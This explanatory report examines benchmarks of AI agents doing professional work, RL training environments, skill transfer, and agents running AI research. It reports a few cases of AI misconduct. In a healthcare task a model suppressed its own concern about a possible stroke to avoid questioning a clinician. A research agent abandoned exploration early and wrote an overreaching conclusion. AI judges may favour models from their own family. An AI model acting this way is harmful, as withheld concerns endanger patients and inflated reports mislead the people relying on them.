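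Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields, with 1,490 tasks across 55. Many tasks come from projects that took experts days or weeks, and many require specialist software, for example to lay out a circuit board or edit visual effects. Programs check the results against references or rubrics, which limits the kind of work the benchmark can include. Reproducing an existing game was suitable, for example, but "Design an RPG game with monsters" was not, because it has no checkable answer.

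When Agents' Last Exam was released in June 2026, the average pass rate on its hardest tier was below 1%. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon was passing 45.9% of the 122 public tasks in a revised version, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first averages many models on the hardest tasks and the second is the best model's score on a public set. A fairer measure of progress is to compare Gemini 4 Carbon's score with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer, which passes 30.3% of the same 122 tasks.

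*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) comes from Surge AI, one of the companies that sell training environments. It has 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, each with a short request, a folder of documents and a long rubric. An attempt passes only if it meets the rubric in full. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in both fields, while the median pass rate across 30 model configurations is 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

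The results for Claude Opus 5.5 show how far the benchmarks still disagree about a single model:

| Benchmark | Average human time | What counts as success | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-Agents | 1.8 hours | All of about 4 criteria | 73.5% (perhaps the share of criteria met) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Often days or weeks for the original projects | Full marks from a program | 43.4% |
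| DAYJOB healthcare | 13.6 hours | All of about 48 criteria | 24.7% |
| DAYJOB finance | 16.6 hours | All of about 58 criteria | 23.9% |
| RLI | 28.9 hours | Work a client would accept, as good as the freelancer's | 21.25% |

### Does longer work explain the low scores?

The benchmark with the shortest tasks has the highest score in this table, and there is a simple reason to expect that. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model does each one correctly 95% of the time, and it never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing the job is

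$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time fails almost two in three 20-step jobs. Its chance of finishing a 40-step job is 13%. To finish 90% of 20-step jobs, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The same arithmetic means scores can rise quickly. Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate on the whole job from 36% to 82%. If the model stays at 95% but catches and repairs half its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% per step, and it completes 60% of jobs.

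But the hours a job takes a person don't reliably indicate how many chances an AI has to fail. GDPval tasks take about seven hours and APEX-Agents tasks about two, yet GPT-5.2 did far better on GDPval. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on RLI also stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Models sometimes take minutes to finish digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

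This trend is based on few successes, 15 projects completed by GPT-5.5 and 20 by Claude Opus 4.8, so different verdicts on a handful of projects could change its slope. Still, a strong effect of length should have been visible, and the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating a time horizon for the RLI. Length probably matters more when comparing similar tasks, such as two software repairs, than different ones, such as a legal memo and an animation.

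### Finding out what the job is

A GDPval request averages 337 words and usually comes with at most one file. DAYJOB requests are shorter but come with more files, averaging 49 words and 20 files in healthcare, and 81 words and 26 files in finance. Some of the files are deliberately irrelevant. The agent has to work out which files matter and whether the person making the request has got something wrong.

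In one finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out. The folder contains a share price in South African cents that someone entered as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended delaying the reports because of two smaller pricing errors, with a net effect of $132,000. It missed the $25.7 million error and said it had found no other reason to delay.

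In a healthcare task, a clinician asks for a quick look at some lab results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. The chart also mentions slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that neck pain could point to a problem with a blood vessel. It then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found the discharge reasonable. It had the relevant medical knowledge but didn't act on it, and a brief that said "check whether this could be a stroke" would probably have prevented the mistake. OpenAI's own experiment fits this explanation, since GPT-5 did worse with shorter GDPval briefs.

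DAYJOB's instructions tell the agent not to ask for clarification, whereas a junior analyst in an office who was unsure about the currency would ask someone. This rule may cause some failures, although the files contained the information needed in these two cases.

Mercor (2026) found in its revised APEX-Agents 1.1 that some models searched for missing information in one run but not in the next. Models also differed from each other in how they searched, with Gemini 3.8 Flash searching the simulated messages in 93.1% of runs. A model can therefore score higher on such a test by checking its messages more consistently, without getting better at law or finance.

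### Nearly right and completely right

Most of these benchmarks can produce two very different numbers from the same attempts:

| Benchmark and model | Complete success | Looser measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-Agents at launch, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 39.5% of criteria met |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% average score with partial credit |
| DAYJOB healthcare, Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 62.4% of attempts meet at least 90% of criteria |
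| DAYJOB finance, Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.9% | 58.3% of attempts meet at least 90% of criteria |

Either column would make an accurate headline. The strict score can seem unfair, since a human expert might also miss one of 48 criteria. Without human scores on the same rubrics, we can't tell from 24.7% how far the model is from a professional. But the looser score can hide a serious mistake. In the fund task, an agent could find the $25.7 million error and still advise releasing the reports as soon as someone confirms the currency, without correcting the price. Finley and colleagues point out that such an attempt could meet 95% of the criteria.

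The compounding calculation can test whether Opus 5.5 fails mostly by missing a single criterion. With 48 criteria, a model that met each one independently about 97% of the time would match Opus 5.5's strict pass rate of 24.7%. It would miss at most one criterion in about 60% of its attempts, compared with 37.8% for Opus 5.5. It would also meet 90% of the criteria in nearly every attempt, while Opus 5.5 fell short of that in more than a third. Rubrics vary in length, so this comparison is rough, but the difference is large. When Opus 5.5 fails, it tends to miss several criteria together, as would happen if it misunderstood the request or started from a wrong number. Strict grading lowers the score, but many of the failures would matter to a client.

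Grading a model's work against a human's tends to be more forgiving than grading it against a long rubric, because the human's work may have faults too. But GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, even though both compare the model's work with a professional's and count equal quality as a success. The gap must therefore come mainly from differences in the tasks and in the tools the model had for them.

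### Files, software and the harness

Most GDPval deliverables are documents, spreadsheets or slides, while most RLI deliverables are visual or audio work. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of early agents' RLI deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts, and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Agents did better at separating vocals from music, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts, all of which depend mainly on text, code or a single image or audio file.

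Some of these failures came from the test setup. According to Brand and Burnham, the first RLI runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software installed. Some agents used a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop, so they had to use a free alternative. A freelancer working under those limits would also do badly. Other agents had to generate video with Google's Veo 3, so their videos had its problems with text.

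For its 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. It also added a second agent to criticise the work, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. These revisions give the agent a chance to correct its mistakes, which the 20-step calculation leaves out. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in this setup.

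The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a much better harness, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. In the new setup, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 (8.3%), but its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. For comparison, the median project had cost the client $200.

The harness can matter as much on spreadsheet tasks. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial-modelling tasks that Snorkel AI also lists, GPT-6 Astra passes 15.8% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 7.9% in ChatGPT. So someone who tries a task in a chat window and someone who reads a leaderboard may form different views of the same model without either being wrong about what they saw.

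The grader needs the software too. In one RLI project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model, and a reviewer has to open the 3D model to notice the defect. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that it had calibrated on older AI models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted only 6.25%, but it still ranked AI models in nearly the right order.

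This is a reason to be cautious about other benchmarks that rely on AI judges, including DAYJOB. DAYJOB's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, can open files and recalculate figures, and specific criteria leave less to subjective judgement. But the judge comes from the same company as the top-ranked model, and models tend to favour work by models from their own family.

### Success once and success every time

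An employer also needs to know whether a model that completes a task once will complete it again. Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on every APEX-Agents task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of individual attempts. It passed 36.7% of tasks at least once and 13.4% all eight times.

The model's successes were concentrated in a subset of the tasks. It reliably completed about 13% of them, completed 23% on some attempts but not others, and never completed 63%. If it had an equal 24% chance on every task, it would have passed 1 − 0.76<sup>8</sup>, or 89%, of tasks at least once in eight attempts, and almost none all eight times.

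This is more useful to an employer than a 24% chance of success on every task, because a firm that could identify the reliable 13% could delegate those tasks and leave the rest to people. But a firm has neither the eight attempts nor the answers used to identify them in the benchmark.

Reliability has improved. On the revised version of the benchmark, Mercor found that GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, the highest share of any model. Other models with similar average scores solved more tasks at least once but were less consistent. A firm that can check results easily, as with a ledger that must balance, might prefer one of those models and run it several times. GPT-6 Astra would be the safer choice for work that is hard to check.

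### From benchmark scores to firms' output

If models can do as much professional work as some benchmarks suggest, the effect should show in what firms produce and earn. Sun and colleagues think the effect has been surprisingly small, though they assume this rather than measure it. They blame benchmarks for mostly leaving out long, realistic workflows, which they say led developers to improve their models at other things. Another explanation is that the abilities are real but firms have been slow to use them.

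Benchmarks test only some of what people do at work, which partly explains why even a very capable tool might raise productivity only modestly. In a survey by Vidgen and colleagues, 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest went on meetings, administration, messages, learning and unproductive time. If AI halved the time that core activities take and changed nothing else, the same output would take 0.53 + 0.47/2 = 0.765 of the original time, so a worker could produce about 31% more. Even if core activities took no time, output would not quite double. Checking the AI's work would reduce these gains.

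The timing gives some support to the view that firms are behind. The best RLI score rose from about 4% in February 2026 to above 20% by the autumn. Companies that planned their use of AI at the start of the year planned around much weaker models, and those that have just bought agents are paying for them before reorganising any work. A small effect on output in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about what the newest models can do.

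Yet benchmark results support the view that high scores overstate usefulness. The same models do much worse when the request is vague, the files are messy or the work has to be completely right, and most jobs have all three features. Brand and Burnham expect that an AI with even very high scores would be a better assistant for separate tasks, but would not necessarily be able to take over whole jobs. They expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, and compare this to how coding agents have already changed programming.

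Both explanations are probably correct, but for different kinds of work. Models can already do a task like a GDPval report, which comes with a complete brief and a reader who can quickly spot a bad result, so any delay in using them is mostly due to the firm. Firms have good reason to hold back on tasks like the fund reports, because the best model fails about three in four DAYJOB attempts and the person who made the request may not notice.

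## Do skills learned in training environments carry over to other kinds of work?

A model that fails at checking fund reports can be trained on more fund reports, but developers can't build an environment for every firm and every job, so the value of an environment depends largely on how far the skills transfer. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, RL on one kind of agent task sometimes improved performance on others by several percentage points and sometimes reduced it. None of the experiments cleanly tested how a model trained on some occupations does at another, which is what employers most need to know.

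### From the next invoice to another profession

Suppose a model has practised on one firm's March invoices. Its new work might differ from that practice a little or a lot:

| Level of transfer | Example |
| --- | --- |
| New tasks in the same environment | The same firm's April invoices |
| A new environment in the same occupation | Another firm's books, in different accounting software |
| Another occupation | Checking a contract, or planning a hospital's shifts |
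| General abilities | Planning, recovering from errors and checking its own work, on any task |

General abilities are the hardest to test, because a benchmark score doesn't show why it rose. A model trained on invoice tasks might score higher on contract tasks because it learned to reread its work, or only because it learned how the harness opens files.

Researchers who report that RL "generalises" may mean generalisation at any of these levels. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a 2026 study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues treat shopping on Amazon and shopping on eBay as the same domain, and shopping and mathematics as different domains. They say that much of the published evidence concerns transfer within a domain.

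### From one shop to other software

The most informative experiment on simulated office work is the one by Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI. After training GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks from their simulated seller of computer parts, they also tested it on benchmarks built by other groups:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL Simple | Calling one software function correctly | 91.5% | 93.5% |
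| BFCL Parallel | Calling several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service at a different retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 108 long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

τ²-Bench Retail is a new environment in the same occupation, so a gain there is what one would hope for. Toolathlon is much further from selling computer parts, since its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers. The gain on it amounts to about seven more tasks out of 108, averaged over three runs.

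The experiment compares the trained model only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show which features of the environment mattered. Mehta and colleagues credit its realism, variety and expert-written rubrics, but 1,000 cruder tasks might have produced the same gain if GLM 4.6 mostly needed practice with tools. The researchers leave that comparison to future work, and ideally someone outside Surge would run it.

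Some evidence suggests that skills learned in a crude imitation of an environment can carry over to the environment itself. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model simulates office software by generating its responses. RL in this simulation raised scores on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, from about 58 to 65 on tasks that use two applications and from 27 to 35 on tasks that use three. On the three-application tasks, it worked better than RL in the real environment. This is narrow transfer, because the simulation copies the same applications that the benchmark uses. RL on a different set of simulated tasks improved scores on τ²-Bench only slightly.

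### When practice makes a model worse

Liu and colleagues found losses. They used four text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (a simulated online shop), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, first imitated examples from three of the four, since it could otherwise do almost nothing in SciWorld. They then trained it by RL on one environment at a time and tested it on the others, repeating each run with three random seeds. The success rates, in percent, were:

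| RL on | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | |

All twelve scores on untrained environments fell, by about 4 points on average. (Another table in the paper gives 17.8 instead of 30.5 for WebShop after training on ALFWorld, which would be a much bigger fall.)

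Training on ALFWorld's chores hurt performance in other environments more than training on Sokoban did, even though the chores are fairly realistic and Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. Liu and colleagues think the damage depends on how much text the model has to read at each step and how long a plan it needs. Four environments are too few to establish this by correlation, so they also tested the effect of adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw in half of the training attempts. Compared with ordinary RL from the same starting point, this raised total scores on the untrained environments by between 6% and 33%. But eight of the nine scores still ended up below where they had started, so the added details mostly reduced the losses.

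A laboratory wouldn't train a model on only one environment, and the study gives a reason to expect a mixture to do better. After RL on Sokoban, the model that had first imitated WebShop examples lost 11% of its WebShop success rate, while a model that had skipped the imitation stage lost 56%. Imitation protected only the skills shown in the examples, which did not include Sokoban. After RL on WebShop, the model that had imitated the examples lost 36% of its Sokoban success rate, while the other model's did not fall.

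These results come from an 8-billion-parameter model playing games and shopping, so they may not hold for a model like GLM 4.6, which is more than 40 times as large. But they do show that RL on agent tasks doesn't always teach general skills.

### The comparison with GPT-3

Mechanize, the environment company that argued for more expensive tasks, is more optimistic about variety. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares RL today with language models before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Until then, developers got the best results by training a model on general text and then tuning it separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on much more varied text and could pick up many tasks from a few examples, without separate tuning. Barnett and colleagues agree that current RL produces brittle skills, but they expect that training across thousands of varied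 environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

They also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need nearly six years of nonstop work to do them. Raising the computation spent on RL to the level of a frontier model's initial training means multiplying it by about 1,000:

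$$\frac{600{,}000 \times 5\ \text{min}}{525{,}600\ \text{min per year}} \times \frac{6\times10^{26}}{6\times10^{23}} \approx 5{,}700\ \text{years}$$

They round this up to about 10,000 years, roughly the labour that went into a product like Windows Server 2008. To get so many tasks, they propose having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification, so that the grader only has to check that the copy behaves like the original.

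Having models rebuild existing programs would supply a large number of training tasks more easily than a wide range of them. GPT-3's training text covered every occupation because people in every occupation write, but these tasks would all involve software. Barnett and colleagues concede that such training might not make a model competent at management or at planning outside software.

The rival hypothesis is that developers must train models for each occupation separately. If Mechanize is right, a model's performance on an occupation left out of training should rise as developers add environments from other occupations, until the omission hardly matters. If the rival hypothesis is right, performance on that occupation should stay flat, or fall as in the Meta experiments, until someone builds environments for it. Under both hypotheses, models should improve at the occupations they were trained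 on, so those gains can't show which hypothesis is right.

### Does variety help?

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test. DeepSeek had an AI agent generate 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. One task is to plan a three-day trip in which the hotel's price limits what the traveller may spend on meals. DeepSeek took a version of the model that had learned only by imitation and trained it by RL on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, whose tools and environments it had not encountered in RL. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had RL only on coding and web search, did not improve on these benchmarks.

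That fits the GPT-3 comparison quite well, since varied practice transferred and practice in two fields didn't. But DeepSeek shows the gains only in a graph, and V3.2-Exp is a separate release that may differ in more than its RL tasks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also seems to conflict with DeepSeek's result, since it reports that RL on coding tasks, of which Xiaomi had more than 100,000, carried over to other kinds of task. Coding practice may transfer only in very large amounts, or the two companies' models may have learned different things beforehand.

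Two smaller experiments support DeepSeek's result. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes RL on about 2,000 tasks set in simulated applications, each with its own database and typically about 35 tools. After this stage, the model scored 7.8 points higher than just before it on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and 9.8 points higher on τ²-Bench Retail. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary RL on 400 tool-use examples raised the scores of small Qwen2.5 models by only about one point on benchmarks with unfamiliar tools. A method that adapted the environment along with the model gained two to four times as much. There was only one run per condition, so a difference of a point or two could be luck.

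Across these experiments, broader training tends to go with better transfer. But the experiments also differ in their models, training methods and number of tasks, and nobody has added occupations one at a time while holding the rest fixed. Skills learned from automatically generated tasks transferred in both DeepSeek's experiment and the *Rufus-Air* one. This counts against Erdil and colleagues' expectation that such tasks would be worth less, though the tasks may cover a narrower range of work, as they also expected.

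These experiments are all far smaller than what Mechanize has in mind. If each of DeepSeek's 4,417 tasks would take a person an hour, together they amount to half a year of nonstop work, or about 1/20,000 of the 10,000 years. Weak transfer in today's experiments therefore wouldn't refute the GPT-3 comparison, and even strong transfer would leave open whether the comparison holds for occupations with little resemblance to those in training.

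One founder of a company that sells environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others. The founder cited no experiment in the interview, but a plausible reason is that most mathematics problems involve no tools, so the model gets no practice at reading an error message or finding the right file. A researcher they interviewed wanted tasks that resemble one another and draw on common skills. On that view, invoices, payroll and expense claims would make a better training set than invoices, animation and contract law. But training on such similar tasks would be less useful for reaching distant occupations.

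### Gains on job benchmarks

Several groups have trained small models on generated office work and tested them on outside job benchmarks. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-R²*, built 4,000 tasks from real files on the web, starting from work activities in O*NET. Their model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated Claude Opus 4.5 on 3,000 tasks and then had RL on the other 1,000. An AI judge scored its GDPval work against rubrics, so these figures aren't comparable with the win-or-tie rates given earlier:

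| Stage | Office files | Other files | All of GDPval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.1% | 37.8% | 32.4% |
| After imitation | 45.9% | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| After RL | 51.5% | 48.9% | 51.0% |

Imitation accounts for about 70% of the total gain. It helped much more with office files (14.8 points) than with other files such as audio and video (5 points), while RL added about 6 points to both. Pan and colleagues conclude that RL is important for generalising beyond particular formats, and the even gain supports this. But it doesn't show whether skills carry over between occupations, because they sorted the tasks by type of file. They also class GDPval as within the domain they trained for. On OfficeQA, a more distant test made up of questions about documents, full training raised the model's score from 2.2% to 14.8%.

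Other projects report gains of varying size. Training on material from *WorkGenesis* raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 13.4% to 25.2% on Artificial Analysis' version of APEX-Agents. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), training on generated workplaces raised the scores of Qwen3.5-27B, already a capable agent, by 4.2 points on APEX-Agents and 3.0 on GDPval.

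*OfficeTown* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the environments caused all of these gains. It trained Qwen3.5-9B in simulated organisations without RL. The model first imitated a stronger model, then learned from another model's guidance on its own attempts. It gained 7.9 points on 79 GDPval tasks but only 5.1 on the test set from the simulated organisations. The scales differ, but if the model had mostly learned how those organisations work, we would expect it to gain more on their test set. Some of the improvement probably came from copying more capable models, which could have happened in almost any setting.

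These projects and the benchmarks all draw on a wide range of work. The projects' results are good evidence that generated workplaces can teach useful skills, but almost no evidence about how well a model would do in an occupation missing from its training set.

### Do models learn to check their work?

If RL teaches general abilities, models should behave differently on unfamiliar tasks as well as score higher. After training on the computer-parts retailer environment, GLM 4.6 took 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 27.9. Mehta and colleagues interpret the extra turns as more thorough exploration and checking. They also compared transcripts from their own environment and found that the trained model applied date limits more consistently and did steps in a sensible order, such as finding the incompatible part before calculating the new total. Pan and colleagues report that their model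 less often submitted a plausible-looking document before properly reading the sources.

Longer attempts are only weak evidence of better judgement, because a model can also waste turns. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a model that checks its own work too much. On some of the unfamiliar benchmarks, its repeated checks pushed the transcript past its 128,000-token limit, which lowered its score. Checking everything twice would be sensible for a ledger with four planted errors, but it can hurt on a task with a tight limit.

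### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

RL can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, so some researchers doubt that it teaches anything new. To test this, researchers usually give the model *k* attempts at each task, both before and after RL, count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and plot the share of tasks solved against *k*.

Suppose RL raises a model's chance of success per attempt on some task from 2% to 20%. The trained model succeeds ten times as often on a single attempt, but given 256 attempts, both models will almost always succeed at least once, so the original model could already do the task before RL. If the original model's chance were zero, it would never succeed, however many attempts it had.

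The strongest result for the sceptics comes from mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, the original model caught up with the RL-trained model when both were given many attempts at each problem, so RL had only made correct answers more frequent. But in the paper's own experiments on agents that use tools, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead of the originals as attempts increased, with three RL algorithms and several small models.

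A widening gap doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of succeeding. If its chance was one in 10,000 per attempt, all 256 attempts would usually fail. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* also reports that RL shifted the agent towards strategies it already used some of the time, and that the improvement came mostly from how the agent used the information it found, rather than from what it searched for.

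The two findings are easier to reconcile for long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 20-step job right half the time completes the whole job about once in a million attempts (0.5<sup>20</sup>), and would need some 730,000 attempts for an even chance of one success. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes 36% of such jobs. RL taught the model no new steps, but gave it the practical ability to finish a job it almost never finished before.

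Both kinds of improvement may be present in the Surge experiment. Before training, GLM 4.6 solved 32 of the 108 Toolathlon tasks at least once in three runs and 10 in all three. After training, it solved 38 at least once and 19 in all three. Three runs are far too few to show that the model couldn't have solved the six extra tasks before training, so the rise from 10 to 19 is the clearer result.

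Greater reliability alone could raise scores on job benchmarks substantially. When Vidgen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on APEX-Agents, it passed 23% of tasks on a single attempt and 40% at least once in eight attempts, with the eighth attempt adding no more than a percentage point. Training that only made GPT-5.2 succeed every time on the tasks it sometimes passed could therefore have raised its score to about 40%. To score much higher, it would have had to solve tasks that it failed on all eight attempts.

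## Do these skills transfer to AI research and development?

Transfer to AI research would have larger consequences than transfer to other paid work, such as bookkeeping, because a model that is good at AI research can help build its successor. Current agents write research code and run experiments well, and they beat skilled people at speeding up small training runs. They are still poor at deciding what to study and when to give up on an idea. The published measurements don't show how much of the agents' research skill came from training on other kinds of work.

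### Five kinds of work

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. The researcher first has to decide whether the question is worth a month's work, then write and debug code that reorders the data. Running the experiments involves renting processors, keeping dozens of training runs going and recording what each one did. The researcher may also have to make the training code faster to afford all the runs. Afterwards, someone has to judge whether a 1% improvement is real or just luck.

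| Part of the work | Closest tasks in existing environments | Can a program grade it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and debugging code | Software repair | Usually, with tests |
| Running experiments | Command-line work and long office tasks | Partly, by checking that the runs finished and the numbers match |
| Optimising training | Making programs faster | Yes, with a clock and a quality check |
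| Choosing questions | Almost none | Hardly, since the answer may take months |
| Judging results | Finding errors in ledgers and reports | Only if someone already knows the right answer |

Of the skills used in AI research and development, writing code is the closest to what developers already train models to do on a large scale. Debugging research code can be harder than repairing ordinary software, because a mistake in a training script often doesn't cause a crash and only makes the resulting model slightly worse. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, in developers' own test reports, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours at optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems.

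Running experiments uses skills that training environments for office work also teach, such as finding the right file, recovering from an error message and keeping track of a long job. On CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

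Choosing research questions is the skill furthest from any existing environment. A rubric for research proposals couldn't reward a proposal for turning out to be right, and a rubric for the memo about dropping a supplier has the same weakness. Judging results overlaps with office work, because noticing that a number can't be correct is much the same skill in a fund report as in a table of experimental results.

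### Practice on research, or transfer to it

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. An agent can enter by editing the training code, running it and reading the time. The speedrun already has an instruction, an environment and a grader, so with little extra work a developer could use it for RL, updating the agent's own weights with the times as rewards. Improvement at speedruns would count as transfer only if the agent had practised other tasks instead, such as software repair or processing invoices.

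Repairing software is similar to AI training speedruns because most of the work in both is coding. Processing invoices has much less in common with speedruns, so mainly general habits, such as checking one's own work, could carry over.

AI developers rarely publish the full list of tasks they train on. When a model's score rises on a research benchmark, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the developer trained it on similar tasks, whether the skill transferred from training on software engineering or office work, or whether the model was already more capable before RL.

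### Research tasks that come with a score

Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR set the pattern for measuring research ability in *RE-Bench* (2024). It has seven research engineering problems, each scored by how much an agent improves the starting code. The human baseline comes from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents.

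The models in that comparison are long out of date, but the method is still useful. It showed that agents made quick early gains and then benefited less than people did from more time. A benchmark with only a two-hour limit would have made the agents look far better than the experts, and one with only a 32-hour limit would have made them look far worse.

Later benchmarks cover more of AI research and development. MLE-Bench uses 75 data-science competitions. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to improve a small language model with further training. MLS-Bench requires new methods, not just better settings, and compares them with expert baselines. ARE-bench (2026) uses material from researchers' working sessions.

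Anthropic repeats a simpler test with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times over the starting code. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

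This is Anthropic's own test, and the company warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because the gain depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. Code that a good engineer has already tuned can be sped up far less. Comparing models is more informative, since each starts from the same code. On this one task, Claude went from somewhat below a skilled person's result to far above it in a year. The task is also as close to an ordinary training environment as research gets, so the result is weak evidence about the parts of research that are harder to check.

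In another Anthropic project, agents researched how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of this gap in about a week. Teams of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

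Anthropic presents this as an open-ended research project that Claude ran end to end. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) classify it as an automatically verifiable task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Both agree that the agents devised every experiment themselves, but that people chose the question and supplied a score for measuring whether an idea worked. An agent with such a score can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best one, but in much research, most of the problem is finding a score worth improving.

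### Research without a score

Earlier projects tested AI on research that lacks such a number by submitting AI-written papers to conferences and workshops, and some passed review. Acceptance is weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because review decisions are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process were repeated.

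Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, instead used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for processors, and full access to the web. The agent couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. One author from each paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as they would a conference submission.

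The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashing processor clusters, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven colleagues the researchers had surveyed beforehand thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The lower-scoring paper was about a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to build a detector that raises an alarm when the model becomes much less accurate on new data, without knowing the right answers for that data. The detector also had to use features specific to this type of model. Within the first 14 hours, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all based on small tests. It had about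 110 hours left but never looked for another approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent's fallback method beat existing ones on artificial data, but on real data it was only a little better than chance.

The other agent, which was studying the personality traits of language models, had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with ideas much like the original authors' and then switched to safer ones. Both used less than half of their budget for model use, so cost didn't stop them.

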